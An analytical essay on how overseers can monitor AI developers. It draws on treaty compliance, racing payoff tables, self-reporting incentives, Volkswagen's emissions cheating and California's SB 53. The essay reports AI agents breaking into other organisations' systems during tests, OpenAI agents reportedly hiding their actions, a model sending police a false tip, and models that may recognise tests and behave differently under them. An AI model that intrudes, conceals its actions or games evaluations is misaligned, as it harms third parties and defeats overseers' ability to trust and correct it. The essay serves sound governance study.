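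The great powers signed an unusually ambitious naval treaty in Washington after the First World War, and they cheated on it. The treaty allowed the United States to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two of the American carriers weighed closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. Neither unclear wording nor a lack of skill can explain these discrepancies. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics limited its response to the ones it knew about.

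Some cases are also hard for the enforcement school to explain. Treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces but included few means of punishing violations. Downs and colleagues answer that these treaties may have been shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. That is plausible, but it shows how much their measure of depth relies on guesses about what states would have done without the treaties.

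Both schools want monitoring. The managerial school values it because a state that expects to be caught has less to gain by cheating. Its critics reply that getting caught matters mainly because of the consequences that follow. For AI, both schools would therefore have an overseer check what developers do, but they would disagree about how to treat developers caught breaking the rules.

### What a developer gains by racing

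The attack on Hugging Face in July partly fits the managerial account. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack another company, and the people in charge did not understand what one of their teams had seen. But OpenAI did decide to restart its tests quickly. A developer that fears an accident also fears that a rival will overtake it, and its fear of being overtaken can be stronger.

Suppose that two developers compete for a market worth 10. Each can either take the time for safety work or race. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. But each developer that races also adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each of them 20, which lowers both developers' expected payoffs by 2.

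| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| A races | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both developers prefer joint caution, where they get 5 each, to a race, where they get 1 each. But if B is careful, A gets 7 by racing and only 5 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −1 by being careful. Racing is better for A by 2 in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the game behind the enforcement school's argument about treaties. In this game, a developer can truthfully tell an overseer that it would like everyone to slow down and still choose to race.

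*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all companies and countries together.

An overseer can change the game by making developers expect a penalty of more than 2 for racing. The longer the safety work takes, the more a rival can gain by skipping it, so a demanding rule needs a larger penalty than an easy one. Technical help would also reduce the temptation to race if it made the safety work quicker.

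The developers might also police each other, provided they compete over many rounds and each can see what the other did. Suppose each promises to be careful until the other races, and then to race in every round after that. A developer that breaks the agreement gains an extra 2 in that round, but gets 1 instead of 5 in every later round. It will keep the agreement if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. The threat fails if one round of racing decides the contest, and it weakens if a violation stays hidden for long.

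The table includes only the two developers. An accident could also hurt people who have no share in the market, so an overseer may want more caution than the developers would choose even if they could hold each other to an agreement.

### How far companies kept the 2023 pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Their promises included testing their models, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

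The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also a way of advertising them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the American testing institute examine their models. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports imply the lower figure.)

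Companies did well where the pledge matched their business interests and badly where keeping it was expensive, which is close to what the enforcement school would predict. Even the high scores don't show that the pledges changed anything, because a company that advertised its models' abilities would probably have done so without a promise to the White House.

The managerial school could find support in the same study. Under one commitment, companies should "generally" empower their trust and safety teams, but it is unclear exactly what would satisfy this. Two researchers scored the companies separately and disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 answers, and the vague wording was a main reason. Some of the companies hardly develop models at all, so they had few weights to protect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that publishes guidance on such commitments,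 averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The guidance may have helped, but the members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which can afford large safety and documentation teams.

The scores don't reliably show which companies broke their pledges. A company that did the work but published nothing about it scored zero, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some high scores were too easy to get, since half the companies passed most of the questions about labelling AI-made sound and images because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them or to keep the public informed. They recommend commitments that are specific, fit the company's business, and can be checked by the public.

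The study does not score the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Those commitments center on safety frameworks, documents in which developers set out how they will handle severe risks. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but only someone with inside access can tell whether the company follows it. Following a lax framework would achieve little anyway. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling convention fully respected their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

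Leading developers also promised the British government in 2023 that its new AI institute could test their models. According to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had allowed this by June 2024, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given access to any model before its release. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". The practical difficulties could evidently be solved, since British testers examined OpenAI's o1 later that year and worked closely with both companies in 2025. But when the companies reportedly withheld new models from the institute in September 2026, it had no power to insist. The managerial school can explain the slow start more easily than the reported refusals, which came after the companies had learned how to do the tests.

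### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI business xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments for companies that train and release the most capable models:

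1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

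The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on a schedule with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

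This improves on the 2023 pledges, because outsiders should be able to find out in January whether a company has hired an auditor, though they will find it harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. OpenAI and Anthropic also need to change little to meet the accord, since they already had internal safety staff and had worked with outside evaluators. The fourth commitment, a board committee, is probably the most demanding for OpenAI, but it has the least firm deadline. Such a committee could help prevent failures like the missed warning signs in May.

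The accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties, though it says that Congress or regulators might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory might still hesitate to embarrass an administration that took two leading models offline in June. But companies cannot know in advance what would provoke such a response, and a company that expects the government to favour it has little reason to worry.

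Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to self-policing. Amodei compares outside evaluators working in AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He agrees with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition, but thinks Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned.

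### What Anthropic's delay cost

An insincere company can make a promise as easily as a sincere one, so an overseer learns little from it. An expensive act is better evidence if a company indifferent to safety would not have done the same. Two announcements on 30 November 2026 show the difference.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model (the stage in which the model learns from enormous amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

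In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning behind such steps. He hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help a company recruit staff and win customers, and competitors copy those practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the payoffs in the table are too pessimistic, because a careful developer gains something in return for the customers it loses. He says the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

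The delay to Anthropic's training run will itself probably make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses its model to estimate a median effect of two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

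Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to research more capable ones. Amodei wants this pause because models that help build their successors could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. The law he proposes would require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During the wait, researchers would still have the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

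Amodei had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these estimates comes close to that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

A delay can be expensive for the company even if it does little for safety. In six weeks, Anthropic could lose customers to a rival that released a better model first. Investors did not seem worried, though. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have been pleased about something else. But if slowing down does raise the company's value, a developer with no interest in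 safety might do it too.

Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which went ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that its effort to stay ahead encourages other companies to race too. The delay is still better evidence of good intentions than a signature on the accord, because Anthropic gave up research time and staff that it could have used on its next model. It shows that the company will make a modest sacrifice, but not what it would do if caution meant losing its lead.

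### OpenAI's offer to accept limits

OpenAI announced *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. In it, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that leading developers agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

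They point to perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a measure of capability. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, calls the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, since a limit that moves whenever developers feel more confident may never stop anyone. A fixed number that outsiders could check would constrain developers, but OpenAI has not committed to one.

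In the payoff table, OpenAI's proposal is an offer to move from the race to joint caution. Any developer would gain from that move, so both sincere and insincere ones have reason to suggest it. OpenAI gives up nothing until its rivals accept. The proposal could still help an overseer, because a company that has publicly called for shared limits will find it harder to oppose a treaty that contains them.

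Competition law complicates such agreements. Rivals who jointly slow down may make everyone safer, but they may also be protecting their profits from each other and from newcomers. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Whatever the companies' motives, an overseer could keep most of the safety benefit by setting the limits itself, so that rivals would not have to negotiate them in private.

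### Developers who mean well and disagree

An overseer and a developer can both want to avoid an accident and still disagree about how likely one is. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. He rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. It wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate such an agreement.

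This kind of disagreement can change what a developer does. In the payoff table, each developer that raced added ten percentage points to the chance of an accident, and racing was the better choice. Suppose each racer added 25 points instead, with everything else the same. A developer that raced alone would get 4, less than the 5 it would get from joint caution. If its rival raced, it would lose 4 by being careful and 5 by racing. Caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did, without any overseer or penalty. The same is true whenever each racer adds more than 20 points.

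Two developers who feared an accident equally could make opposite choices if one estimated the added risk at 10 percentage points and the other at 25. The people who lead AI companies are likely to be more optimistic, since those who think the technology is too dangerous to build have a reason to work elsewhere. Even an overseer that fully trusted a developer's intentions would therefore need its own estimate of the risk.

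## Does the threat of punishment make developers hide problems?

An overseer needs to hear about incidents to estimate the risk independently, and the developer usually knows about them first. Advocates of partnership warn that a developer that expects punishment will hide its incidents. Advocates of inspection reply that a developer with nothing to fear has little reason to report them either. Economists have worked out that whether a violator comes forward depends mostly on the difference between the penalty for a violation it reports and the penalty for one it hides.

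### When a violator reports itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement. Suppose a developer has broken a rule and knows it. If it keeps quiet, the overseer finds out with probability p and imposes a penalty F, as in the inspection game, so silence costs pF on average. If it reports the violation, it pays a smaller penalty r for certain. It will report when

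r ≤ pF

If F = 100, r must be 10 or less when the chance of detection is 10%, and 1 or less when it is 1%.

This leniency need not encourage violations. A developer deciding whether to break the rule expects to lose 10 on average without it, and almost as much with it if r is just under 10. Kaplow and Shavell describe two advantages. The overseer saves the cost of finding the violators who come forward, and those violators face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

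The discount for self-reporting has to be much bigger than many people would think fair. A regulator that halves the fine will hear only from violators who think they have at least an even chance of getting caught. When the chance is 1%, the regulator has to forgive 99% of the penalty to get them to report, and the rule was hardly deterring anyone anyway. Leniency is therefore most useful where detection is likely, so its advocates have reason to want inspectors too.

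Raising F also helps, as long as r stays the same. With a fine of 200 for hidden violations and a 10% chance of detection, developers will report if r is 20 or less. But if the higher fine applies whether or not a developer reports, nobody gains by reporting. Higher fines also give developers more reason to avoid detection. If a developer can cut its chance of getting caught from 10% to 5% by writing less down, it saves an average of 5 when the fine is 100, and 50 when the fine is 1,000.

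### Publicity and lost profits

A developer that admits a violation may lose customers or investors as well as paying a fine. Call this cost h, and suppose that the developer bears it whenever the matter becomes known, whoever reveals it. Reporting then costs r + h, and silence costs p(F + h) on average. The developer will report when

r ≤ pF − (1 − p)h

With p = 0.1, F = 100 and h = 12, the right-hand side is −0.8, so even complete forgiveness would not be enough to get the developer to report. The overseer would have to pay the developer to do so.

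This is the case for confidential reports. If a report stays secret, the developer avoids h by reporting but still risks it by keeping quiet. The highest penalty it will accept rises to p(F + h), or 11.2, because fear of exposure now gives it a reason to report. The secrecy doesn't have to be perfect, since the limit would still be 5.2 if half of all reports leaked. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works on this principle, though it protects individual pilots more than airlines.

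Confidentiality can't remove every cost of reporting. A developer that reports a dangerous flaw in its next model may have to postpone the launch and lose profits, whether or not the public hears about the flaw. Lost profits enter the formula the same way as h. If they come to 12, secrecy won't reduce them, so the overseer has to raise its chance of detecting the flaw. At p = 0.3, the developer would accept a penalty of up to 21.6 for reporting.

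Developers sometimes confess publicly because the public is harder on companies that hide things. If an exposed cover-up does 60 units of reputational damage and a prompt admission does 12, a developer with a 10% chance of getting caught will admit the violation as long as r is no more than 4.

All of this assumes that the developer knows what it did, but an AI developer may not. If every discovery brings a duty to report and a possible fine, it may prefer not to look very hard for problems. An overseer can discourage this by making poor monitoring itself a violation.

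### Polluters who confessed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried leniency on a large scale. Under its Audit Policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through its own regular checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. The company must also find the violation before the regulator would have found it anyway, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

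*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported themselves went on to comply better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement resources away from these companies, which could make their records look better than they were, because inspectors who visit less often find less. For this reason, an earlier version of the study, from 2008, also looked at pollution itself. It reported that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but it found strong evidence of this only at facilities with clean records, and none at facilities with a history of problems.

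Short and Toffel's other study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), examined what regulators can do to make companies keep such promises, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* puts the sample at hundreds of facilities and sums up the advice to regulators as watching companies rather than warning them.

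One explanation is that a manager who commits to self-policing under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. But regulators did not choose at random which companies to threaten. They may have picked ones that were likely to break their promises anyway, though the researchers' data included each company's past compliance. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that an overseer should leave companies alone to keep them honest. The companies that did best were under heavy surveillance, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

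Enforcement also seems to increase self-reporting. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), the same two researchers found that facilities were more likely to report violations under the Audit Policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they received immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Kaplow and Shavell's condition predicts both effects, since a recent inspection raises a company's estimate of p and immunity lowers r.

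Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies had reported themselves with violations that the EPA had found. The self-reported ones were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Large violations usually cost more to correct and do more damage to a company's reputation, so a reduced fine may not be enough to persuade companies to report them. An AI overseer could likewise receive many reports about late documents and none about a model that had escaped.

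There is also some evidence that prosecution works better than self-policing. The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes a study by Paul Stretesky and colleagues that compared changes in toxic releases with criminal cases and companies' own reports. Both were associated with less pollution, prosecutions more strongly. Many other things affect pollution, so this does not prove that prosecutions caused the larger fall.

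### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen concealed a large emissions violation despite formal testing. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The software ran the full pollution controls during a test and cut them back on the road. In September 2015 the EPA announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

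Outsiders who weren't looking for cheating exposed the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected to show that diesel cars sold in America were clean. It hired engineers from West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The results came out in May 2014.

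Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator retested the cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company formally admitted the cheating only in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. When it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, it admitted that staff had destroyed documents and that an employee had told the Californian regulator about the cheating in August 2015, against supervisors' instructions.

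The threat of punishment probably encouraged the cover-up in its last year. But Volkswagen had installed the software to sell cars, long before anyone threatened it, and it would have lost those sales by confessing early, however lenient the regulator was. Once regulators withheld their approval, Volkswagen could no longer protect most of those sales by staying silent.

AI models that recognise tests could mislead an overseer in the same way, even if their developer was honest. The overseer would also need to examine models in ordinary use, as the engineers from West Virginia did with cars.

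### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

Several AI companies revealed in 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The companies differed in how quickly they found out and whether anyone else had made a disclosure first.

| Developer | What its models did | When it became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face went public on 16 July; OpenAI's internal alert came on 19 July and its announcement on 21 July |
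| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic announced them between 30 July and 9 September |
| Meta | Broke into another company's systems during a test | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems | Google confirmed it in September |
| Anthropic | Sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder in July | Anthropic published its account on 9 October |

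OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence of openness because the victim had already gone public. With the same illustrative values of F and h, if OpenAI put the chance of exposure at 90%, it would have reported the attack for any penalty up to 88.8.

Anthropic did more than the minimum in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The paper explains that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic could have blamed the error, but it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

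Anthropic had an easier decision than OpenAI in one respect, because the first company to admit such an incident gets most of the attention. If going second reduced the reputational damage from 12 to 4, a developer with a 10% chance of getting caught would report as long as the penalty for a reported incident was no more than 6.4. If it had to go first, it would need a reward. This may help explain why Anthropic, Meta and Google followed within weeks. CNN's headline on Meta's incident, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), presented it as another case of something already reported. An overseer could use this effect by asking all developers to report by the same date, so that none had to go first.

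The false police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and did little damage because the police had marked it as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic published the case along with other unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

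Fear of punishment doesn't explain most of these delays, because for much of the time the companies did not know what their models had done. Promising leniency can't get a developer to report something it hasn't noticed. The models sometimes made their actions harder to discover. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done, and that the company spent the following months reviewing their activities and notifying organisations the agents had affected.

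But a company can choose how hard it looks for problems. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the attack. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (summarised in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead.

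OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August but, according to the lawmakers, left out the employees' warnings. This looks more like the hiding that advocates of partnership predict, though Casar could not fine OpenAI for what it told him. The company may have worried about its reputation, or about other people quoting its answer in lawsuits. An overseer's offer to waive its own fines would not remove either worry.

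### California's duty to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control or the theft of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

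The law has one category of incident that does not require anyone to get hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's agents met those conditions in July. Legislators narrowed an earlier draft of the law, partly by limiting some categories to incidents that actually caused harm, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Most of the near misses that pilots report to NASA would fall outside a definition that requires actual harm.

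A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without names.

The law imposes no fine for the incident itself, so r is often zero. The fine for failing to report is at most $1 million, down from $10 million in the earlier draft. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom it is less than 0.2% of revenue. Smaller developers of the most advanced models have the same duty to report but face no fine under that provision. A company deciding whether to conceal an incident would probably think much more about its customers and investors than about either penalty.

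A report could still get a developer into trouble if it revealed that the company had ignored its own safety framework. That violation also carries a fine of up to $1 million, and the law does not reduce the fine for companies that report themselves. The 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they identify incidents, and the state can fine them for not doing what they wrote. But a company that promised very little monitoring could comply with its framework and still miss most incidents.

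### The dismissed researchers

Employees who are willing to take the risk can tell an overseer what their company won't. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR.

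According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the three people who wrote the outside report on the attack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the employees of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

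The three published a four-page letter on 8 October and gave their explanations online. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was told he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

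OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The leader also strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations that OpenAI keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere. In a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

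Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI has not said specifically what the researchers shared, and the messages that might have shown whether they did anything wrong have disappeared. A company whose model designs are worth billions does need to be able to fire people who leak them. That October, police also arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

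Even if OpenAI was right, the effect on the remaining staff matters to an overseer. The dismissed researchers wrote that their colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If employees don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, the cautious ones will avoid those conversations. An employee who reveals a problem risks their career to prevent a harm that would mostly fall on other people, so their incentives differ from the company's, and reducing the company's fine does not help them.

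### Whom the law protects

California's law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's reporting and transparency rules. The protection applies even if they are mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

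If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can also block the dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter.

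These protections apply only when an employee reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring reported to people on this list, though they would still have had to show that the danger was serious enough. Korbak's conversations with METR would not qualify under this part of the law, whatever he said in them, because it does not list outside evaluators.

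The rules also leave out many people who could notice a problem. Legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to the Assembly's analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Employees outside the safety teams keep Californian workers' general right to report violations of the law, but an alarming discovery about a model may not involve one.

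One reason to limit the list of recipients is that a spy could also use the legal protection if it let employees give secrets to anyone who claimed to be an evaluator. Legislators could instead add only government-approved evaluators who are bound to secrecy. Employees could then report dangers to people who understood them without exposing the company's designs to competitors.

Private arrangements currently don't let every employee speak to outside assessors in confidence. When OpenAI began admitting a new group of assessors in November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that one of them, Apollo Research, had to involve the company before any substantive conversation with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee who wants to warn an assessor about a manager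 would have to let the company know first. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, but this would help only as long as he kept the promise.

An international overseer would have to secure whistleblower protection country by country. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's rules cover only employees whose contracts come under Californian law, so they do not help an engineer with a contract under British or Chinese law. Even an employee in San Francisco who took evidence of a dangerous model to an international agency would be outside the new protections, because the agency is not on the law's list of approved recipients. A treaty could oblige its members to include the agency in their own laws.

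## Does close cooperation weaken the overseer?

An employee is more likely to confide in an evaluator who has worked alongside the safety team for months than in a stranger. But during those months the evaluator may also make friends at the company, come to sympathize with its deadlines and perhaps receive a job offer. Critics of safety partnerships fear that an overseer this close to a developer will gradually stop acting for the public. Defenders doubt that a more distant overseer can learn enough about the developer to do the job.

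### How capture happens

The modern theory of regulatory capture began in 1971, when the American economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. He wrote that an industry's regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this line to today's technology companies. In the classic case, established companies support strict licensing because it keeps out new competitors. Later researchers added cases in which companies obtain weak rules, or strong rules that nobody enforces.

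Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Lobbying for a good rule is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad decision that industry did nothing to bring about. The definition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires, but it does mean that a meeting between an official and a company is not in itself proof of capture.

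Companies can influence an overseer in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Route | How it works | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | A company argues for weaker rules in hearings and private meetings | Publish the meetings; support groups that argue the other side |
| Movement of staff | An official who hopes to join a developer avoids offending it | Enforce conflict-of-interest rules; make government careers more attractive |
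| Dependence for information | The company decides what the overseer learns | Require reports and verify them |
| Shared outlook | Officials trust people with similar friends, training or status | None established |
| Dependence on access | An evaluator who criticises one model may not get to test the next | Give evaluators a legal right of access |

Dependence on access matters most for evaluators without legal powers. After OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld models from Britain's AI Security Institute, other evaluators may soften their next reports without anyone asking them to. A shared outlook is even harder to detect, because officials who have come to think like the industry will believe they are being reasonable.

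Even without any influence from industry, an honest overseer can fail by becoming complacent, when it has found nothing wrong for a long time and stops looking hard. Suppose an overseer initially sees an even chance that a developer's systems contain a serious flaw. Each inspection has a 10% chance of finding the flaw if there is one, independently of the others. After five inspections that find nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is 0.9⁵/(1 + 0.9⁵), or 37%. But if the overseer believes that each inspection has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, it will estimate 3% and probably move on to another developer.

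Close cooperation can encourage an overseer to overrate its tests, because years of pleasant and productive meetings make it more confident without making the tests any better. The tests also become less likely to reveal a flaw as AI models get better at recognising them, and the overseer may not notice the change. Hiring inspectors who have never worked in the industry would reduce the risk of capture, but they could overrate their tests just as badly.

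### When chemical companies policed themselves

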